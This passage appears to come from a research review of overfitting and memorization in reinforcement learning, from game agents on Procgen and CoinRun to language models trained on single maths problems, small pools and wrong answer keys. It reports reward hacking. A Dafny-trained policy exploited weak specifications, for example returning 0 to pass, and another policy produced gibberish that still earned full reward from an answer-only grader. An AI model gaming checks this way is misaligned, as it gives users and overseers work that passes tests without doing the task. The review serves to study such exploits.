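The same group extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Procgen benchmark. They trained agents on pools of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted to the small pools, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many of the games, once the pool passed a certain size,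 the training score again rose as more levels were added.

A Procgen experiment also tested the effect of task order. Every episode began on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level in a fixed sequence only after completing the current one. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level. They became competent on the first several but learned almost nothing general, judging by their test scores on levels in random order. Although the supply of levels was nominally unlimited, the fixed order kept the agents training on a handful of them. A pool's nominal size can therefore overstate how many tasks a policy practises.

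### Irrelevant cues on the screen

To memorize a level, an agent needs some way to recognize it, or at least to tell how far through it it has progressed. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that use irrelevant details for this in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 47 Sonic levels with a reward for moving right, then tested them on 11 others. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent's choices highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with background objects such as clouds. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could reach the target training reward of 5,000, because the display changed as the agent progressed through the level.

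Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the test score from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 40, so this modest improvement is probably real. The agents still had other cues to rely on, and the test scores stayed far below 5,000.

Song and colleagues describe the general problem with a simple model. What the agent sees in level θ is

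observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where s is the true state of the game, f produces the features that mean the same thing in every level, g_θ produces those that are peculiar to level θ, and h combines the two. In a single level, both parts reveal the state, so a policy can rely on either one and earn the same reward. In a new level, g changes and a policy that relied on it fails. Each extra training level makes relying on g harder, because the policy has to fit a different version of g for every level. In a simplified control problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant features.

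But more levels do not help if the misleading cue is the same in all of them. In the game CoinRun, the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) moved it to random places at test time, and the trained agents generally ran past it to the end. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. That agent got the moved coin 59.1% of the time, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding hazards. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, however, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

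Atari's Pong has a shared cue of this sort, since the opponent's paddle follows the ball and so reveals its height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work in which agents relied on the paddle and did worse when the opponent was hidden or behaved differently. The paper's own tests covered variations of 17 Atari games, most of which were meant to be no harder for people than the originals. Every type of agent tested did significantly worse on the variations overall, even though training had included sticky actions at the recommended 25%.

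### Differences from language models

The same comparison of scores on training tasks and new tasks works for language models, and the broad effect of pool size probably applies to them too. *RLVE* (2025), which trained language models on generated tasks, found that training on more kinds of environment improved results on held-out environments, and likens this to the Procgen findings.

The specific level counts are much less likely to transfer to language models. The game agents started with random weights and had to learn what a wall or an enemy looks like. A language model can already read its tasks and often solve some of them, so it may need fewer tasks to improve at the general skill. It may also memorize with far fewer attempts, since finishing a CoinRun level takes 50 to 500 well-chosen actions, while the stored answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number. Khatri and colleagues'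 long mathematics run made about 290 attempts per task. This is close to the figure for 8,000 levels in CoinRun, where the deeper network had almost no gap between training and test levels. That result is consistent with the mathematics run, which kept improving on held-out problems, but the two settings differ too much for the match to be strong evidence.

The effect of model size is also hard to extrapolate. Most of these networks had fewer than a million parameters. When Song and colleagues showed agents only the irrelevant features, a simple network could memorize 30 levels, but a larger, deeper one could not memorize even two. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. On 10,000 levels with half the rewards flipped, their bigger networks scored 1.6, compared with 1.2 for the standard ones.

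These experiments also give little evidence of when memorization begins, because most of them report scores only at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues did track test scores throughout, and a few agents trained on small pools of mazes got worse on new mazes over time. Agents trained on larger pools mostly stayed stable.

The largest difference is that the reward was essentially correct in CoinRun, Procgen and the mazes without flips. Atari scores have some known loopholes, and Machado and colleagues mention agents that circle endlessly for small rewards instead of pursuing the game's main goal. But an agent that has memorized a CoinRun level still has to reach the coin, so the level-count results are evidence about overfitting, not about how pool size affects the exploitation of a faulty grader. The nearest parallel to a shared exploit is the coin that never moved, where a pool of 100,000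 levels gave almost no protection.

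## Maths runs that repeat one problem or a small subset

Models can train repeatedly on the same mathematics problems with little harm. In the most extreme published case, a model trained on one problem for up to 2,000 steps became almost as good at mathematics as a model trained on 1,209 problems. Models trained on larger pools do overfit after enough passes, somewhere between 25 and 100 in the most direct test. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with correct answer keys, and the researchers measured accuracy on new problems but did not look for exploits.

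### A pool of one problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. They filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem and sampled 8 rollouts per copy. Over 2,000 steps, this amounts to 256,000 copies of the problem and about two million rollouts.

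The most closely studied problem is about wind pressure on a sail, which varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.699. The untrained model could usually do everything up to that step. The answer key gives 12.8, but the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. To earn full reward, it had to replace the more accurate answer with the one in the key, which is a mild case of answer recall.

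The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for models trained on the sail problem alone and on the full pool.

| Model | Untrained | One problem | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
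| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

A geometry problem worked slightly better for the first model. It raised the average to 35.7 and the score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0 to 73.6, the same MATH500 score as the full pool gave. To find promising problems, Wang and colleagues had first trained on all 1,209 for 500 steps and ranked them by how much their pass rates varied, so the method did not save any data. But the choice of problem did not need to be exact, since 12 of the 14 they tried singly brought MATH500 to between 64.0 and 74.4. The other two almost never produced a reward, one because its answer key was wrong and the other because it was too hard. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

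These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the same six benchmarks. This also hides any later decline. Nearly every run on the Llama model began to get worse before step 200, regardless of pool size. The distilled DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on 4 or 16 problems. The long, stable runs therefore depended partly on using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

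### Improvement after saturation

Training accuracy on both the sail problem and the geometry problem came close to 100% before step 100, but test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the sail problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the geometry problem. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) measures gains before and after saturation separately in runs on 8 to 2,048 problems.

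The policy eventually overfit, after about 1,400 steps on the sail problem and 1,800 on the geometry problem. By step 1,860, its responses to the sail problem were long stretches of multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. They still earned full reward because the grader checked only the final answer. Yet the same checkpoint scored 74% on MATH500 and wrote readable solutions there. On one cubic equation, it tried a different method from the one the step-1,300 checkpoint had used.

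When every rollout in a group succeeds, the advantages are all zero, so it is not obvious how a policy can keep learning from a problem it already solves. Wang and colleagues point to the entropy bonus in their training set-up, which rewards the policy for varied outputs. This variety causes occasional mistakes, which keep the advantages from falling to zero.

A model that fails only 0.5% of its rollouts could still get a training signal at every step. By a rough calculation, about 3.9% of groups of 8 would contain a failure, or about 5 of the 128 groups in each step. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38, so every step would still strongly discourage whatever the failed rollouts did. A run that visited the problem only once per step would see a group with a failure about once every 25 steps.

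On this account, the one problem constrains exploration. The entropy bonus pushes the policy to try new ways of reasoning, and the reward suppresses any that make it fail a problem it could already solve. Wang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, but their ablations fit it. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature, which makes outputs more random, added another 0.8.

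The paper also compares the effect with grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and starts to generalize only much later. Grokking depends heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Here, weight decay made almost no difference, and the reward-driven part of the update alone brought the MATH500 score to 71.8.

In ordinary runs, problems the model has already mastered produce too few failures for the policy to learn much from them. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting rollouts partway through a wrong answer so that failures become common again.

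### New skills or existing ones

A single problem about a sail contains very little mathematics, so the model probably already had most of the skills it showed after training. According to this elicitation explanation, the run makes existing abilities more reliable and teaches few new ones. Wang and colleagues largely agree, and take their results as evidence that base models already reason well. Researchers still disagree about which existing abilities the training brings out.

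Much of the gain came from formatting. The benchmarks require the final answer in a marked box, and the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used the box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses. About 40% of its responses also ended in repeated text. To measure the effect of formatting, Wang and colleagues trained the model with a reward for any answer that the software could read, right or wrong. This alone raised its MATH500 score from 36.0 to about 65. In the conference version of the paper, they attribute 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained to something beyond format correction.

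Prompting also produced much of the gain for the 7B model. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution before each test question, the untrained model's average score rose from 22.4 to 37.4, compared with 40.2 after training on the problem. The 1.5B model reached only 25.5 with prompting, compared with 35.0 after training. So the 7B model could already do most of what training brought out, but the 1.5B model needed training to do it reliably.

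*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined when such surprising results hold. It measured how good a model already was at a task by its pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training on very little data, or with unreliable rewards, worked mainly on tasks where pass@k was already high. On unfamiliar tasks both methods failed, although standard training still worked.

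Their experiments included random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right. These raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8 to 57.5, while correct rewards raised it to 71.0. On SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the model started at 1.5 and reached 10.2 with random rewards and 42.6 with correct ones. Random rewards lowered the MATH500 score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, from 32.5 to 26.8.

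One version of the elicitation explanation is that Qwen models have seen the benchmarks before and training helps them recall the answers. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 21.2% of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds that training on incorrect rewards raised Qwen3-8B's scores but not those of Llama or OLMo models, and attributes the difference to memorized answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that only correct rewards led to sustained gains when researchers used newly generated arithmetic problems, which also supports this explanation.

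Leaked answers can't be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of puzzles with invented operations from 27.2 to 53.6, although the model could not complete the text of any of the puzzles. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Training probably brings out both recalled answers and real skills, in proportions that depend on the model and the benchmark.

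Reinforcement learning can also go beyond elicitation. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) concludes, from experiments in a small artificial world, that whether a model learns a new behaviour depends on how many groups of rollouts are likely to contain a success that uses it. When that number is near the threshold, the result depends on chance. The same number determines whether a rare exploit gets any reinforcement. In the single-problem runs, the useful behaviour was common from the start, so almost any solvable problem could reinforce it. These runs are therefore weak evidence about how many distinct problems a model needs in order to learn something new.

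### A fixed budget spread over fewer problems

Developers more often need to know how far they can stretch a pool of hundreds or thousands of problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this by fixing the total amount of training data and varying the number of distinct problems:

distinct problems × reuse factor = total training data

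The reuse factor is the number of visits per problem. With a total of 50,000 visits, for example, a reuse factor of 25 would mean 2,000 distinct problems and a factor of 100 would mean 500. Fixing the total matters because adding epochs also lengthens training, which can hide the harm from repetition.

This comparison used both base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Each run used its own random subset of mathematics problems with the same mix of difficulty, and every pass went from the easiest to the hardest. Test loss, the share of 500 held-out problems that the model got wrong, did not rise significantly up to a reuse factor of 25, but the models clearly overfitted at 100.

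The lack of any visible cost at 25 is informative, because the experiment should have detected a large one. In the same paper, Tan and colleagues found that test loss L falls with the amount of distinct training data D roughly as

L ∝ D^(−k), with k = K ÷ (1 + N₀/N)

where N is the size of the model and K and N₀ are fitted constants. For a 7B base model, their constants give a k of about 0.05. If only the first of the 25 visits had taught the model anything, its loss should have been about 25^0.05, or 1.17, times as high as with all-new problems. A loss of 0.66 would have become about 0.78. Repeated 7B runs differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.015, so a gap that large would have been hard to miss. Up to 25 visits, a repeated problem seems to have been worth nearly as much as a new one.

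For these models, the limit lies somewhere between 25 and 100 visits per problem. More visits always came with a smaller pool of problems, so the reuse test can't establish which of the two caused the overfitting. It also covered only mathematics and one family of models.

Two other sets of runs had broadly similar results. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on the MATH training set. After the fifth epoch, the success rate on training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. The share of training weight on problems that the policy already solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. The later epochs also made the correct solutions less varied. In *Prompt replay* (2026), waiting 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps before reusing a problem led to similar results, although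 the researchers had expected the shortest wait to cause overfitting. Their method also capped the number of reuses, so this comparison tests the spacing of reuses more than their total number.

Wang and colleagues' run on all 1,209 problems is also consistent with a limit of this size. Its test scores did not improve noticeably after step 1,000 (about 106 visits per problem), and then began to drop while training accuracy was still rising.

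It is harder to explain why a single problem could be repeated far more often than that without harm. One possibility is that the policy rarely fails a problem it has solved, so further training on it changes the policy little. A pool of several hundred, by contrast, still contains problems whose answers the policy can't derive, and memorizing those answers is the easiest way to gain reward. The single-problem runs also began from a model with severe formatting faults, so it could improve a lot before any overfitting showed.

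*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a contrasting case, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy worked solutions. It found that training repeatedly on a small set worked better than using more data, even though 16 epochs were enough for the model to memorize the text almost perfectly.

Tan and colleagues measured accuracy on new problems, using the same kind of answer matching as in training. Their limit therefore applies to overfitting, and models could start exploiting grader flaws before or after that point.

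### A program-verification run of 13 epochs

The Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* is less reassuring, because the policy found exploits long before it had trained on each task 25 times. For this MIT master's thesis, Max Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write the missing part of a program from a description and a formal specification. A program received a reward of 1 if the Dafny verifier proved that it met the specification and 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification. Programs that altered the specification or used known ways to disable the proof received 0.

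The pool contained 618 tasks, with another 265 for validation. Each step used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts per task, or about 64,000 training rollouts over 500 steps. The estimated number of verifier calls is about three times as high, so any pool size calculated from the calls would be about three times too large.

| Step | Epochs | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not reported | 0.022 |
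| 430 | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Max Tan interprets the last rows as a sign of over-optimization, but the fall in validation reward is weak evidence for this. It represents about 11 fewer verified programs out of 265, with one attempt at each. Step 430 also had the highest score of about 100 validation checks, so a later score would probably have been somewhat lower even without overfitting.

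The programs themselves are the stronger evidence of over-optimization. Max Tan examined the outputs for five validation tasks at each checkpoint and found that the policy had learned to exploit poor specifications. The formal specification for one task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative, so a program that returned 0 passed. Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that already did this, so the policy called that function. The policy's programs became short early in training and settled into repeated templates.

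The verifier correctly accepted these programs because they met the specifications, but the specifications did not capture the intended tasks. The policy also used these shortcuts on validation tasks it had never trained on, which raised the validation reward. Some of the rise from 0.022 to 0.581 was therefore already over-optimization, well before the peak. Five tasks are too few to estimate how much.

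Max Tan then used a language model to score tasks from a larger benchmark for faithfulness, leaked solutions and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. In a new run on these tasks, validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 after 5.7 epochs, then fell to 0.097 by epoch 7.1. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so memorizing the training tasks does not explain the decline. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* interprets the new run's lower rewards as a sign that the filter removed easy ways to score. But the filter also removed easy tasks, and the new run used a different output format, so the difference in reward between the two runs does not cleanly measure how much the first policy had relied on exploits.

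### Why flawed graders may be less forgiving

In the single-problem runs, the memorized answer was correct or nearly correct. Once the policy gave that answer almost every time, each update suppressed the few rollouts that got it wrong, and this may be what kept training useful. With a flawed grader, the same process could preserve an exploit. Suppose a policy passes a programming task by printing 0 on nearly every attempt. If one rollout in a group of eight was instead a genuine but imperfect solution, it would be the only failure and would get an advantage of −2.65. Further training on the task would make genuine attempts even rarer. A result from Wang and colleagues gives some support to this concern. When they changed the stored answer to 4, a wrong answer that the model could guess, the best MATH500 score was 57.0 instead of 74.8.

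The starting model also matters. The sail problem was nearly solved before training began, so honest reasoning could earn reward from the first step. The Dafny policy almost never succeeded at first, so its tasks were more like the hard problems on which Lyu and colleagues saw junk answers take hold.

Good scores on new problems would not rule out exploits on the training tasks either. The policy's gibberish on the sail problem did not appear in its test solutions and could not be detected from its benchmark scores. A policy could similarly learn a faulty program for one badly tested task and still do well on every benchmark.

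## Small pools and wrong answer keys

Memorization is hard to detect when the answer key is correct, because a policy that recalls the answer earns the same reward as one that derives it. Wrong keys make memorization easier to detect, since sound reasoning rarely leads to the answer in the key. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues varied the size of the task pool in one set of runs and corrupted the answer keys in another. Wrong keys did the most harm to the models that needed large pools.

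### Pools of 8 to 2,048 problems

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and generated graph puzzles. For each model, they sampled 16 answers per problem and kept only the problems with 1 to 15 correct answers. They then drew pools of 8, 32, 64, 512 and 2,048 problems of mixed difficulty from those that remained. This matched the problems to each model's ability, so a model that learned its pool quickly did not simply have easier problems.

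Every run lasted 496 steps, with 64 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. In the smallest pool, which had 8 problems, each problem appeared 8 times per step and about 3,970 times over the full run. Each problem appeared an average of 62 times in the pool of 512 and 15.5 times in the pool of 2,048.

To compare how quickly models ran out of things to learn from their pools, Rahman and colleagues defined a saturation step:

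saturation step = the first step t at which r(t) ≥ 0.99 × r_max

Here r(t) is the average training reward at step t, and r_max is the highest value it reaches in the run. The search excludes the last 50 steps. The threshold depends on the run's maximum, so a run can saturate while its reward is still well below 1. The table gives results for pools of 8 problems, with visits calculated from the batch size.

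| Model and domain | Saturation step | Visits per problem by then | Test | Gain by saturation | Best later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 302 | 2,416 | MATH-500 | 29.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 170 | 1,360 | MATH-500 | 32.1 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, maths | 55 | 440 | MATH-500 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, science | 268 | 2,144 | SCP-Hard | 14.5 | +1.1 |
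| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 161 | 1,288 | SCP-Hard | 6.4 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, science | 61 | 488 | SCP-Hard | 1.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, graphs | 150 | 1,200 | Largest Island | 19.8 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, graphs | 29 | 232 | Largest Island | 1.8 | +1.0 |

In every domain, Llama saturated several times sooner than Qwen. On eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving for 302 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B saturated at step 55 and gained 10.8. Rahman and colleagues conclude that how long a model trains before it saturates is the main factor in whether it generalizes. They argue that a model that saturates quickly has memorized its problems, while a slower one is still learning methods that work on other problems.

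The contrast in test scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Wang and colleagues raised the same Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about 29 points with a reward only for readable answers, so much of its gain here could also come from learning formatting. Llama had already been instruction-tuned and had less formatting to learn. The order of the saturation steps also does not always match the order of the gains. The general Qwen model saturated at step 170 but gained slightly more on MATH-500 than the maths model did (a fuller table in the paper gives the general model's gain as 42.6). On Quantum Lock, the other graph puzzle, Llama gained 10.1 points and Qwen 8.3.

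The effect of pool size is more direct evidence. On maths and science, the Qwen models did about equally well on in-domain tests with 8 problems as with 2,048, while the Llama models needed at least 512 to generalize meaningfully. Qwen's performance also depended on pool size for the graph puzzles, which are rare in pre-training data. Llama had only 256 puzzles to train on after filtering, so the experiment could not test the 512-problem threshold on puzzles.

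In maths, a larger pool of problems helped Llama only once it had almost nothing left to learn from a small one. When its run on 8 problems saturated at step 55, its run on 2,048 problems had visited each one less than twice and scored an average of 0.9 points lower on related tests. In science, however, the run on the larger pool was already 5.1 points ahead when the small run saturated.

The software sorted problems by how often the model had solved them, then took one from each level in turn, starting with the hardest. If it followed this rule exactly, the smallest pool was also the hardest for both model families, which complicates comparisons between pool sizes. The pool of 8 would have contained problems with 1 to 8 successes in 16 attempts, an average pass rate of 28%. The larger pools covered all 15 levels and would average about 50% if evenly filled.

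### Keys made from the model's own mistakes

In the second experiment, Rahman and colleagues used pools of 2,048 problems and replaced the answer keys for a chosen share of the problems. They sampled 96 responses to each selected problem and made the model's most frequent wrong answer the new key. During training, the grader rejected the right answer to each of these problems and rewarded the wrong answer stored as its key.

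When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, test scores in most settings stayed close to those from clean training. The Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% wrong keys. Llama got worse on maths and science from 50% onwards, as did Qwen on the graph puzzles. These are the same combinations of model and domain that depended on pool size.

In most settings, more corruption also lowered the training reward throughout the run. Llama on maths was the exception, with nearly identical reward curves at every corruption level from 0% to 90%. At 90%, the reward mostly measures how often the policy gives the wrong answers in the key, so Llama must have been matching wrong keys about as well as right ones. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a policy fitting its grader's errors, and it could not be detected from the training reward alone.

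A flat curve could also mean that Llama already gave the stored mistakes as often as the right answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that keys made from a model's own errors can be very easy to match. Their Qwen2.5-Math-7B earned 149% more reward on average with such keys than with correct ones. But they used problems that the model had answered wrongly, whereas the pools in the Llama experiment were meant to have an average pass rate near 50%. Wrong answers to a problem are also usually split among several values, so the most common mistake should have started out rarer on average than the right answer. This suggests that Llama learned many of the wrong keys during the run.

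If so, it learned them after seeing each problem only 15 or 16 times. Tan and colleagues saw no significant harm from reuse when each problem was seen 25 times with correct keys, but the limit they found may not be safe for a run whose keys are wrong.

The reward curve does not show what kind of learning took place. Llama may have learned by answer recall, storing over a thousand separate answers. It may also have become more prone to common mistakes generally, since every wrong key was a mistake it already tended to make. That would be closer to a shared exploit, and a larger pool would not prevent it. One test would be to take new problems, find the original model's most frequent wrong answer to each, and check whether training made the policy give those answers more often.

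### Why the model's own errors are the harsher test

A wrong key affects the policy only if some rollout matches it. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the policy can produce the stored answer and inactive if it can't. An inactive key makes every rollout fail, so the policy learns nothing from that visit to the task, while an active key gives positive advantages to wrong answers that match it.

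Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with each of two kinds of wrong answer key, inactive and active. Inactive keys were text that the model was unlikely to write, and active keys were wrong answers that it produced during training. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on six maths benchmarks and 27.7 on three tests of other subjects.

| Share of wrong keys | Inactive: maths / other | Active: maths / other |
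|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 / 60.9 | 38.2 / 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 / 58.0 | 37.0 / 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 / 57.2 | 35.5 / 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 / 54.7 | 35.0 / 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 / 51.8 | 21.7 / 25.8 |

With 90% inactive keys, the model still did far better than before training, but with 90% active keys it did worse. Nearly all the keys in the Llama and Qwen experiment were active at the start, because Rahman and colleagues took them from the model's samples.

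The harm also took time to appear. In a run with 50% wrong keys, the policy's most common answer became correct more often on both groups of problems in the early phase. Only later did the wrongly keyed problems fall behind. Yang and colleagues explain this by transfer between problems. Training on correct keys makes correct reasoning more likely everywhere, including on problems where the grader punishes it. In their theory, correct answers win out early in training as long as the share of wrong keys stays below

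critical share = c × G_clean ÷ (c × G_clean + G_wrong)

where c measures how strongly learning transfers from correctly keyed problems to the others, and the two G terms are the average sizes of the advantages on each group. If the advantages are equal and c is 1, the critical share is 50%. If c is 0.25, it falls to 20%. This could help explain why Qwen tolerated more corruption on maths than on graph puzzles, since skills from pre-training would give it more to transfer, but nobody measured c in those runs.

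Yang and colleagues also tried a pool of 4,000 problems with 50% wrong keys. With active keys, the maths average was 37.8, compared with 35.5 for the pool of 800, and the average on other subjects was 55.3, compared with 49.1. More problems helped even though the proportion of errors stayed the same, much as a larger pool helped the maze agents trained with flipped rewards. The larger pool may also have meant a longer run, so the gain may not be due to less repetition.

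### How much corruption is tolerable

The finding that Qwen tolerates 70% wrong keys calls for some caution, because Zhu and Kang found a flaw in earlier work with similar results. A widely used set of "incorrect" answers contained many correct ones. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checking software didn't recognize an equivalent form of the key's answer. Using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems with truly wrong keys.

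After three epochs on these keys, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after clean training, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two other groups of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Smaller shares of wrong keys did less damage, starting with a 1.5% loss when 10% were wrong, but Zhu and Kang found no harmless level.

The corrupted keys in the Llama and Qwen experiment could have the same flaw. Rahman and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if their checking software gave it no reward, then used the most frequent wrong answer as the replacement key. If the original key was wrong, or the software failed to recognize an equivalent form of the right answer, the most frequent "wrong" answer could easily be correct. If 16% of the replacements were correct, a nominal corruption rate of 70% would really be about 59%. A model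 said to "tolerate" corrupted keys can keep most of its gain over the starting point and still finish several points below a model trained on clean keys.

Zhu and Kang's second experiment used errors that people had made. They took 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset in which a model translates questions into database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correction. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, for ten epochs on either the original or the corrected version. On a corrected benchmark, accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original tasks than after training on the corrected ones, and the larger models were affected too. Of these experiments, this is probably the closest to a practical case of a small pool with wrong answer keys.

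Grading errors that stay the same are worse for repeated training than random ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a grader that makes random mistakes and finds that they mainly slow learning, as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. When it accepts wrong answers more often, training makes the policy worse. Random mistakes on a problem tend to cancel out over many visits, but a wrong answer key makes the grader reject the right answer and accept the same wrong one every time. Even if most keys in a pool are correct, each visit to a wrongly keyed problem therefore pushes the policy in the wrong direction on that problem.

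### Reasoning that does not support the answer

A policy that has memorized an answer still has to write something before it, so Rahman and colleagues examined whether the written reasoning supported the final answer, a property they call faithfulness. A response can be faithful but wrong if a mistaken derivation leads to the stated result. In an extreme unfaithful example from another of their runs, a model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. That run rewarded the model for agreement among its own rollouts, and the model had learned to end every response with 0.

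OpenAI's o3 graded each response for faithfulness, giving it a 1 if the reasoning led to the answer, 0.5 if it had major gaps and 0 if it did not support the answer. At selected steps, o3 graded 16 responses to each of 8 training problems. In the 8-problem maths runs, Llama's correct responses were much less likely to get a 1 than Qwen's. Llama's responses were also more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety did not cause its early saturation.

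Llama's low faithfulness is consistent with it having memorized the answers, but faithfulness did not distinguish the models in every domain. Every model scored high on science, and Llama and the Qwen maths model scored about the same on graph puzzles. A combined measure, the variety of approaches among faithful responses only, ranked the best generalizer first in all three domains, though with so few models this could be partly luck. Wang and colleagues' single-problem run also showed that a model can reason unfaithfully on training problems without losing the general skill.

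The measure also relies heavily on the judge. Rahman and colleagues compared o3's judgments with those of two other models on 16 responses, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.752 with one model and 0.649 with the other, and a small manual check found fair agreement with the judges. All 16 responses came from a Qwen model, but the main conclusion depends on Llama's responses, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well o3 judged those.

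Rahman and colleagues also tested whether training before reinforcement learning could change the outcome. They took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and pre-trained one copy further on 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned each copy on 43,500 maths problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only, and applied reinforcement learning with either 8 problems or 70% of the answer keys wrong.

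When the training set had 8 problems, only the models fine-tuned on reasoning traces gained substantially. They also saturated later and wrote more faithful reasoning. When 70% of the answer keys were wrong, only the models with extra pre-training improved. Combining extra pre-training with fine-tuning on traces worked best in both cases.

Preparation can therefore reduce a model's tendency to memorize a small pool. It is less certain that faithfulness is the cause, because fine-tuning on traces also taught the models to write much longer reasoning and used about 1 billion tokens, compared with 0.27 billion for solutions only. The comparison with the standard Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is also hard to interpret. That model made no progress on 8 problems in this experiment but had gained 10.8 points in the first one. This may be partly because the new runs allowed responses four times as long.

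### False statements learned in a single epoch

All the experiments above repeated their problems. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, looked for memorization after training on each problem only once. They focused on false statements in the reasoning of rollouts that reached the right answer. A model asked for the world's highest mountain might write that Everest is in Arizona and still answer correctly. The grader checks only the answer, so the update reinforces the false statement too.

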